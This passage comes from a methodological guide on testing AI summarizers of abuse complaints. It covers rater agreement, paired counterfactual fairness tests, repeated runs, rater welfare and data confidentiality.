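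Human labels were not a firm standard either. Three paid raters labelled 60 answers, and the kappa between any two of them ranged from about zero to 0.23. Most answers complied, which lowers kappa, but the raters clearly struggled to agree on the exceptions. Two of the three judge models also slightly favored their own answers when applying their own company's rules. It is safer to use a judge that isn't among the models under test, as Zhou and colleagues did.

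### Changing one detail at a time

The scores for one complaint can't show whether a model treats people differently. A paired test changes one detail, such as gender, occupation or language, and compares the summaries. Rickman bases the care-record study on a definition called counterfactual fairness. In simplified form, it requires that for every possible output *y*:

P(*y* | person has attribute *a*) = P(*y* | same person has attribute *b* instead)

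Two summaries rarely match word for word, so testers compare their scores. If testers change the night pharmacist to a night cleaner, the complaint still has 11 critical facts, and the model's summary should include as many of them as before.

Swapping gender needs more care because it can change the situation in an account of abuse. Testers should not compare how frightening or serious a model makes the two versions sound, since that could reasonably differ. But whether a woman or a man said "no", the summary should include the refusal and the name or role of the person who ignored it. Testers can therefore still fairly compare the two summaries on recall and on whether they identify who did what.

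The pairs themselves need checking. Rickman discarded any pair in which the swap had changed the number of sentences or their length, apart from gendered words. Rickman also used the original records to test three programs that measure positive or negative tone, and dropped one that scored the male and female versions of the same record differently, because its bias would have looked like the summarizer's. The other two programs' scores for the summaries were barely correlated (0.09), which is a good reason to count facts instead of measuring tone.

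Suppose a team runs 200 pairs and checks only whether each summary keeps the "no". In 18 pairs the model drops it only for the cleaner, and in 6 pairs only for the pharmacist. The pairs in which both summaries keep it or both drop it aren't evidence of a difference. If occupation made no difference, each of the other 24 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence that the model treats cleaners' refusals as less important.

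A team comparing languages needs the same document in each one, as in the Swiss court test, and someone fluent in each to check the facts. A judge that works well in English may miss a softened verb in Italian.

### Repeated runs

The same request can produce a good summary in one run and a bad one in the next. Three runs, as in the Swiss court test, are enough to compare average rates over hundreds of documents, but they often miss a rare fault in a single document. If a model drops the "no" in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is:

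1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance is 27% with three runs and reaches 95% with 29. A team could summarize every document three times, then summarize a few documents with especially important facts 30 times each.

Grading the same summaries repeatedly checks whether the judge is consistent. When Zhou and colleagues did this three times, the results hardly changed, particularly for completeness. The study didn't test whether the summarizers were consistent, because each model wrote only one summary per conversation.

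### Practitioners, survivors and access to the data

People with different experience notice different faults. A caseworker can say whether a summary is enough to decide on an investigation. Survivors can say how it treats the complainant, much as they rated chatbot advice for Prakash and colleagues. A tester could ask them:

- Is it clear who did this?
- Does anything suggest that she was to blame?
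- If this were about you, would you want these readers to see it?

Testers should report the raters' backgrounds with the results. Prakash and colleagues, for example, disclose that none of them has experienced partner abuse. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study of posts from marginalized communities in which annotators who knew about gang activity strongly disagreed with those who didn't. Averaging the ratings of such groups would hide what the better-informed group noticed.

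An investigator and a survivor may legitimately disagree about a summary. The investigator may want it to include the exact date, while the survivor may worry that the date identifies the complainant. The team should report both answers and decide according to the reader's purpose. If two investigators with the same instructions disagree, the question they were asked is probably too vague.

Good planning can reduce how much distressing material raters have to read. Prakash and colleagues first evaluated GPT-4o's answers to all 193 of their questions. For the other three models, they read the answers to only 49 questions because no new kinds of error were appearing. Reading a smaller sample works for common faults but is risky for exposure, since a fault that occurs once in 200 summaries has a 78% chance of not appearing in 49.

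Raters should know beforehand what the documents describe, and be able to skip one or stop without losing pay. Softening the source text to protect them would ruin the test, because they could no longer tell whether the model had softened it. Softening also didn't make the participants in HateBuffer feel better. Survivors don't have to provide their own experiences as test material. Prakash and colleagues used questions from public forums and published research, and avoided working through survivors' actual situations because it might retraumatize them. Most of the testing can use invented complaints, with a smaller set of real ones at the end to check that the results hold.

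Real complaints should stay on systems that are allowed to hold them, and so the model that grades the summaries should run on such a system too. An employer that sends a complaint to an outside company's model for grading has disclosed it. Wuhrmann and colleagues restrict access to their test set even though it comes from public rulings. A team that works with private complaints can publish its method, its scores and some invented examples. It should protect the lists of critical facts as carefully as the complaints, because each list gathers the most sensitive parts of someone's case.
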